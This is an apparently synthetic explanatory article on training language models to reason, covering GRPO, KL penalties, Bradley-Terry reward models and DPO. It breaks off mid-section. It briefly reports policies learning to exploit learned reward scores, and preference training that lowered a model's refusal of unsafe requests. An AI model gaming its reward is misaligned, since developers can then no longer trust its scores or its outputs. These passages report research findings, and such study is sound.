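# Preference pairs and reward models for training language models to reason

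## How a language model learns to reason from feedback

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably solve problems. The training that follows is called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides it into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example solutions; preference tuning, where a learned judge compares its outputs; and reinforcement learning against a program's check, such as a unit test.

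In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, and here the action is a whole response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$, as the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and training changes how probable each one is.

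Models that reason usually write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is part of the response, so any update that makes the response more likely also makes the chain of thought more likely, whether its reasoning is good or bad.

### Three solutions to one problem

Pens cost 2 dollars for 3. What do 12 cost?

- Solution A: 12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 2 dollars, so the total is 8.
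- Solution B: 12 times 2 is 24.
- Solution C: 12 pens make 2 groups. Each group costs 4 dollars, so the total is 8.

A and C reach the right answer, but only A's reasoning is sound. C halves the number of groups and doubles the price, and the two errors cancel. Which solution a judge prefers depends on how the judge reads them. Anyone who checks each line will rank A first, but could reasonably prefer either B or C for second place, since B misreads the price once and then multiplies correctly, while C makes two errors and ends on the correct figure. A judge who reads only the last line cannot tell A from C.

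Human judges often disagree about which text is best. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The texts were summaries and passages of prose. People should agree far more often about a sum with a known answer, but ranking two flawed solutions is closer to judging prose.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can raise its accuracy without making its reasoning clearer or more important to its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model (Qwen2.5-3B) this way on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They tested whether the model used its chain of thought by cutting the chain short at each token and measuring how far the model's answer shifted. They tested whether the chain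 was clear by deleting the answer from it and asking a second model to work out the answer, once with the question in view and once without. Accuracy rose over training, but use of the chain fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and clarity fell on 17. Both properties improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This is partly because many of the tasks need no written working. Where the chains ended up unused and unclear, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

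Solution C would pass both of those tests, because its answer follows from its chain and a reader could recover the 8. Soundness is a stricter requirement. *CoT-Pass@K*, which *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) attributes to Wen and colleagues, measures it by giving credit only if at least one of K sampled solutions has both a correct answer and a valid chain. Solution A would earn credit but C would not, though a person or a model has to judge whether the chain is valid.

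### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to teach a model. A developer collects good solutions, A among them, and adjusts the model so that each token of a solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The model is never trained on B, so it gets no information about what is wrong with B. Someone also has to write the solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a widely copied reasoning model, the company DeepSeek argues that human-written reasoning is expensive to scale and that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples. DeepSeek therefore skipped imitation in its first attempt. That model reasoned well but wrote poorly, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the released model, the company added a few thousand example solutions at the start of training.

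Reinforcement learning lets the policy write its own solutions. The trainer samples responses, gives each a number called the reward, and changes the policy so that high-reward responses become likelier. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might write, and its gradient has a simple form, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out for this kind of training:

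$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and supervised fine-tuning follows the same direction. Reinforcement learning therefore amounts to imitating the model's own samples, weighted by reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, use this to compare training methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1, and the other methods differ in where the examples come from and how the weight depends on the reward. In their tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct solutions from the current policy clearly beat fine-tuning on correct solutions from the starting model. The difference appeared late in training, once the current policy had moved further from the starting model.

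If the reward is 1 for the answer 8 and 0 for anything else, A and C carry the same weight.

### Expected reward minus a penalty for drift

Trainers often maximise something other than the bare expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

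Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero if the two assign the same probability to every response, and large if the policy now gives high probability to responses the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

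An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose the reference model writes only our three solutions, A with probability 0.2, B with 0.7 and C with 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.3 and its KL divergence from itself is 0, so its objective is 0.3 for any $\beta$. A policy that never writes B and keeps the two-to-one ratio between A and C earns a reward of 1 at a KL divergence of 1.20. Its objective is 0.88 with $\beta=0.1$, much better than the reference model's, but −0.20 with $\beta=1$, which is worse.

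A policy that writes only A also gets a reward of 1, but its KL divergence is 1.61, so with $\beta=0.1$ its objective value is 0.84. This is lower than the value for the policy that still writes C a third of the time. Giving up C increases the divergence without increasing the reward, because the reward doesn't measure what is wrong with C. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

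The original reasons for the penalty come from work with learned rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI, gives two reasons. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their judges rated only its style and they expected nonsense without the penalty.

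These reasons apply only partly when a program checks the answer, since an answer matcher does not become less accurate on unfamiliar prose. Developers have therefore made different choices about the KL term. DeepSeek kept it for R1 with a very small coefficient, 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the term on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its start anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because two models would not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, removing the term made training collapse when rewards were sparse. But those controlled experiments trained models from scratch and measured drift from the policy that had just produced the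 samples, so they are weak evidence about whether a pretrained model needs an anchor to its starting point.

### Best-of-N

A reward can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, a scorer rates each, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

With the probabilities above and N = 8, at least one sample will be solution A 83% of the time, assuming independent draws. A scorer that always ranks A first would therefore raise the share of sound solutions from 20% to 83%. If the scorer instead ranks C first, perhaps because talk of groups and prices looks thorough, it will select C whenever C is among the eight samples. That happens 57% of the time, although the model writes C only 10% of the time. Selection amplifies the scorer's mistaken rankings as well as its correct ones, and drawing more samples increases the effect.

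An answer matcher usually can't select among sampled answers to a user's new question, because nobody has the answer key. This is one reason learned scorers remain useful for reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists their three main uses as selecting among samples, filtering training data and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

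### GRPO, with numbers

Raw rewards work poorly as weights in the gradient. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the plain gradient raises the probability of bad responses too, only less strongly than that of good ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy normally does on the prompt, so that only better-than-usual responses are reinforced. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in earlier work, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline.

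Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, to get rid of the second network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is the weight on response $i$. Suppose the policy answers the pen problem 8 times and writes A once, C once and B six times. An answer matcher gives A and C a reward of 1 and each B a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The weights sum to zero.

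When the reward depends only on the whole solution, every token in it gets the same advantage. So "2 groups" and "4 dollars" in solution C each get +1.73, the same as the correct steps in A.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20%, the objective stops rewarding further change in that direction. For a token that starts at probability 0.01, for example, it stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012. Any KL penalty is a separate term in the objective. Shao and colleagues used GRPO with a learned reward model, 64 samples per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like the one about pens, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH.

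If all 8 responses earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This also happens with four As and four Cs, because an answer matcher marks all eight correct, so the policy gets no push from C towards A. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only the KL term, if present, still acts on such a group.

Silent groups, in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of 8 is silent with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is 66% for a problem it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the average at 44% across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset. *DAPO* discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong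 answers. When this was added as the last of several changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 points.

The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. With one correct response in 8, that response gets +2.65; with four correct, each gets +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the resulting reweighting of problems by difficulty as a bias, and the variant Dr. GRPO removes the division. Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards, the whole update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. A one-in-8 group then counts 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, which suggests the bias may be useful, though each simulated "prompt" was a single adjustable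 probability rather than a language model writing text.

### Where the reward comes from

This training method does not depend on where the reward comes from. The reward can start from a preference, in which a person or another AI model ranks A above B without scoring either. It can also be a score from a model fitted to many such comparisons, or the result of a program that checks the final answer against the correct one. DeepSeek used all of these for R1. For general helpfulness, it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses, then trained a reward model on 66,000 of the resulting preferences. For mathematics and code, it used answer matching and test cases instead of learned scores, because it had seen policies learn to exploit such scores in large training runs. Liu and colleagues argue that checking answers with a program also has limits, since it requires problems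 with known answers and usually gives one result at the end, with no feedback on the intermediate steps.

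## From comparisons to a reward score

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the pen problem, A might be the chosen response and B the rejected one. The pair records only which response was preferred, not by how much or why.

People find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who can't decide whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train reinforcement learning agents on tasks whose reward was hard to write down. OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised the approach for language models in 2022. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons and used its scores to train the language model further.

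### Where the labels come from

Good human labels take a lot of work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs from NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use language models. The researchers discarded a pair if any annotator marked it as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three closest judgements and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Agreement in the final dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), partly because the filter removed disagreement.

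Annotators with the right training can follow an argument line by line, but the label doesn't show whether they did. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, "much better" can mean that one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or that the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. Keywords in the annotators' written reasons point to correctness in 49% of cases (62% for science questions), to clarity and structure in 50%, and to length in 31%. Under the guidelines, annotators should also weigh the impact of mistakes rather than count them. In the example given, a question about who won a football tournament, an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city beats one with the wrong winner but the right date and city. By the same logic, solution C, with two errors and the right total, would beat solution B.

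AI judges are cheaper, but their labels are only as good as their understanding of the problem. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified six biases in the judges of that time, including a preference for longer responses and for specific details such as figures and citations. They also report that GPT-3.5 scored 29% and GPT-4o 86% on pairs in which the wrong response is polished but answers a slightly different question. Current judges are far stronger, but a judge that doesn't understand why C's steps are wrong still can't base its label on those errors.

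A program can also supply labels. It marks each sampled solution right or wrong, and the developer pairs every right one with every wrong one. The group of eight in the GRPO example (one A, one C and six Bs) yields 12 pairs, with A as the chosen response in six and C in the other six. These labels don't depend on anyone's taste, but no pair compares A with C, so a reward model could learn to prefer A only indirectly, from other problems where the same kind of faulty step led to a wrong answer.

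### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Turning pairs into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking items by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs, uses the same assumption.

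The scorer is usually a language model itself. In place of the layer that predicts the next token, it has a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training then looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of $\sigma(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-))$ over all pairs, where $y_i^+$ is the chosen response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the loss:

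$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is $\sigma(1)=0.731$. If the label is A, the loss is $-\log 0.731=0.313$. If the label is B, the loss is $-\log 0.269=1.313$, which is larger by exactly the difference between the scores.

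The size of the update also depends on the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. When the scores differ by 1, this is 0.269 for the expected label and 0.731 for the reversed one. When they differ by 4, the values are 0.018 and 0.982, so a wrong label on a pair the model has learned well produces a gradient about 55 times as large as a correct label would.

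If every label favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows, so no finite pair of scores minimises it. How large the scores get then depends partly on when training stops. Wang, Zeng and colleagues stop after one pass through the data because models trained with this kind of loss overfit beyond that.

### Why a score is neither a grade nor a probability

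Adding 100 to the score of every response to the pen problem gives A 101.2 and B 100.2, but the difference is still 1, so the loss doesn't change. More generally, Zhao proves that adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone leaves every preference probability unchanged. The data therefore can't fix a zero point for any prompt, so a score of 1.2 on one problem and 0.9 on another doesn't mean that the first solution is better.

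The value $\sigma(1.2)=0.77$ is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B, not the chance that A is correct. Only differences between scores have a meaning, and they measure how reliably labellers prefer one response to the other. Both responses may be wrong, and a trivial slip will produce a large difference if every labeller notices it.

The missing zero point doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares responses to one prompt, or GRPO, which removes $c(x)$ by subtracting the group's average. It matters when a developer wants to keep only solutions that score above some threshold, for instance to filter training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this objection and adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor the scores. In its tests, the extra labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. But ranking accuracy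 is a poor measure of the benefit, because a ranking doesn't depend on where zero lies.

### Noisy labels

Random labeling errors shrink the fitted reward differences but don't change the order of the responses, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. If annotators accidentally reverse a tenth of their labels, A's win rate over B falls from 73.1% to 68.5%, and the fitted difference falls from 1 to 0.78. A difference of 4 shrinks to about 2.

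Systematic errors are worse, because more data reinforces them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that noise typically varies by example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. They used a tool to find suspect labels in five public datasets. The share of examples it flagged ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% in SHP, which is drawn from online forums.

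The top figure is hard to believe, since labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be almost random. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on pairs labelled by a stronger reward model. The model trained on SHP matched those labels 78% of the time, and the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF matched them 75% of the time. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate labelled example, so a bad response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled even though the comparison was right.

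### Preferences that no set of scores can match

Under the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real preferences can be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to different qualities dominating different comparisons. Judges might prefer A to B for its final answer, B to C because B makes only one error, and C to A because both give 8 as the final answer and C reads more smoothly.

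Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If the dataset contains all three pairings equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing. If nobody compares C with A, the best fit ranks A above B and B above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although C would win 67% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues prove what training converges to in such cases. Write $p^*$ for the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$. The expected loss is then

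$$\mathcal{L}(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the scores, and the average counts each pair as often as the dataset compares it. The KL divergence here is between two predictions of who wins, rather than between two policies. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with frequent comparisons counting for more. The 50% and the 80% above are both closest fits of this kind, and they differ only because the datasets compared different pairs.

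More data brings the model closer to that compromise, but not all the way to the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences among 16 items. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the assumption and 6.6 when they broke it, even though the scores approached the same target in both cases.

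They also show that the assumption holds if, for each prompt, the developer draws the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response independently from another. The best score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second. Editing one response to produce the other breaks this independence and may make the model a poor fit. This is a problem for reasoning, where an obvious way to make a pair is to corrupt one step of a sound solution, for example by changing "4 groups" to "2 groups".

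### Mixed labellers and mixed qualities

Preferences can also fail to fit because labellers differ. Suppose 70% of labellers look only at the layout and slightly prefer C to A, while 30% check every line and strongly prefer A. C wins 70% of comparisons, so the fitted score puts it 0.85 above A, however strongly the minority feels. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the learner doesn't observe, and the dataset draws its pairs uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of winning rather than their average value to the labellers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites work by Qin and colleagues that found that identifying which types of labeller are present requires rankings of three or more responses,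 not just pairs.

Even a single labeller cares about several qualities, but the model combines them into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limitations, and adds that it can't represent ties and tends to favour long responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of length on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong responses separately. A reward model they trained on HelpSteer3's general, science and code pairs scored the right response higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was long. The same network trained on the multilingual pairs fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so most of the weakness seems to come from the data, not the loss.

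For the code pairs, for example, the guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 54.8%, barely better than guessing, on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that chosen/rejected labels alone can't teach fine distinctions of quality. They also train the reward model to predict separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, though such ratings are harder to collect.

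### Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs

Another remedy is to add pairs in which the better-looking response is the wrong one. NVIDIA did this for the reward model behind its Nemotron-Cascade reasoning models. The full mixture has 82,000 pairs (Wang, Lee and colleagues, *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). About 10,000 come from HelpSteer2, an earlier human-labelled dataset, and 36,000 come from HelpSteer3, excluding pairs that annotators scored as ties. The rest, about 36,000 by subtraction, are synthetic.

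To make a synthetic pair, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a prompt into a similar one whose correct answer looks like an answer to the original but isn't. For the pen problem, a rewrite might be "Pens cost 3 dollars for 2. What do 12 cost?" DeepSeek-V3 answers the original prompt, and its answer becomes the chosen response. A newer, stronger version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answers the rewritten prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. In this example, the rejected response would be a fluent, correct solution to the rewritten problem, with 18 dollars as its answer.

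The stronger model writes the bad responses because, if it wrote the good ones, a reward model could tell the two apart by polish alone. The method follows Park and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write the bad responses and took the good ones from GPT-3.5 or existing datasets. They also asked strong models to write answers with deliberate errors. Adding 8,504 pairs of both kinds to 268,000 human preferences improved their judge in every category of three benchmarks. Wang, Lee and colleagues also tried asking for subtle errors, but without success.

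Off-topic pairs train the reward model to check that a response answers the question, but they teach it little about whether one reasoning step follows from another, because each step of the rejected solution may be valid. The result of Pukdee and colleagues also suggests a side effect. When chosen and rejected responses come from two different models, the best score measures which model probably wrote the response. Training on the synthetic pairs alone would therefore reward sounding like the weaker model as well as staying on topic. The human-labelled pairs, which make up more than half of the total, presumably limit this effect.

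Wang, Lee and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the mixture for one pass, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They then left mathematics and competitive programming out of the reinforcement learning that used the model's scores, because answer checks and test cases gave more reliable rewards for those tasks. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on the AIME 2025 competition dropped by 2%.

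## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the reinforcement learning objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty.

### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt $x$, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by an exponential of the reward, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

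$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression for the reward into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

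The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

In the pen problem, the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If an answer matcher supplies the reward and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes them with probabilities 0.36, 0.46 and 0.18. Its objective is 0.42, compared with the reference model's 0.30. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponential multiplies the probabilities of A and C by about 22,000 before normalization, and B's probability falls almost to zero.

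The formula for the reward can't be used as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore cancels, like any other function $c(x)$ added to the scores. DPO then puts the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$:

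$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $\hat r$ as the score. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. No responses have to be sampled during training. At the start, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

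For each pair, the update trains the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the size of the update is proportional to the probability, according to the scores, that the rejected response is better. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and none of their tasks involved reasoning. In summarisation, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO with a learned reward model.

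### What the equivalence needs

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising the same objective as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. This equivalence depends on three assumptions, all of which are harder to satisfy when training models to reason.

Preferences have to follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite scores. If they are circular, both methods can only approximate them. When an answer matcher supplies the labels, a correct solution always beats a wrong one, so no finite score difference minimises the loss. In the two-stage method, the reward model's scores are still finite when its training stops, and the KL penalty then limits how far they move the policy. DPO has only one stage, so the longer it trains on such labels, the further it can push the rejected response towards zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Conditional Equivalence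 of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fisch and colleagues in which the implicit rewards drift towards infinite size, often leaving even chosen responses with almost no probability.

The pairs also have to cover the responses the policy might come to write. The proof requires only that the reference model give every response some probability, which language models do. But suppose the dataset compares A with B and contains no comparisons with C. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that writes A two thirds of the time and C one third, with B at about 0.0001, has a loss of 0.313. A policy that writes C 99% of the time and A 1%, with B at about 0.0000016, has the same loss because the ratio of A to B is the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy would produce C during training and the reward model would score it, though the score could be wrong.

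Finally, the derivation assumes an exact optimum over all possible policies. In practice, a network can't set the probability of each response independently, and developers stop training before the DPO loss reaches its minimum. The resulting policy is still optimal for its own implicit reward, as every policy is, but that reward may differ from the one a separate reward model would have learned from the same pairs.

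Yang and colleagues argue for a fourth premise, that the optimal policy must give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one, but $Z(x)$ cancels without it. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for the pen problem still writes B more often than A, and DPO with full coverage and true Bradley–Terry labels would reach the same policy. They are right, though, that DPO improves the chosen response only relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely. They add that shrinking gradients can keep the policy in this state. This seems less worrying at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, however strongly the reference model favours the wrong response.

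### When the chosen solution becomes less likely

Suppose that, with $\beta=0.1$, training lowers the chosen solution's log-ratio to the reference model from 0 to −2 and the rejected solution's from 0 to −12. The implicit rewards are then −0.2 and −1.2. Their difference is 1, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, the same loss that log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give. But the policy is now 7.4 times less likely to write the chosen solution than before, and about 163,000 times less likely to write the rejected one. The probability lost by both solutions has gone to other responses.

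Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced the catastrophic kind by training on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

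A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token. The update moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Most of what these two words share, including their negative meaning, cancels in that difference, and what remains can point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

The same cancellation affects long solutions that are nearly identical. If the chosen response is solution A and the rejected one is a copy with "2 groups" in place of "4 groups", the text before the changed number is the same in both, so its gradients cancel exactly. After the number, the same words follow in almost the same context. Lowering their probability in the rejected copy also tends to lower it in A, because the model's internal states at those points are similar. The training signal that raises their probability in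 A may not make up for this, since a word that is already almost certain can gain very little log-probability but can lose any amount.

This is worse for longer solutions because a solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each of 500 tokens becomes just 1% less likely, the whole solution becomes about 150 times less likely.

Razin and colleagues measure the risk with a score built from internal states. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal states across the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

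$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

They sorted chat datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five levels and trained on each group separately. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Overlap in wording is therefore a poor predictor by itself, although ordinary chat pairs seldom differ by only one number. The rejected response was often longer in the high-scoring pairs, as it would be if a short correct solution were paired with a long, wandering wrong one.

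Displacement also made a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse such requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

*ChainPrune* (2026) describes a similar failure in reasoning. The aim was to shorten chains of thought by training on pairs in which the shorter solution was preferred. In one example, both solutions to an equation use the same mathematical steps. Reasoning got worse under both DPO and SimPO, a variant with no reference model. The paper's explanation is that the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions tend to rise and fall together.

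### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early attempt to make DPO work for reasoning, added a term that directly rewards the policy for making the chosen solution likely. The researchers started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and an answer matcher sorted them into correct and incorrect. The researchers added the human-written solution to the correct set so that even hard problems had a correct solution to pair. They then formed ten pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round remained after filtering.

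The loss for each pair was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

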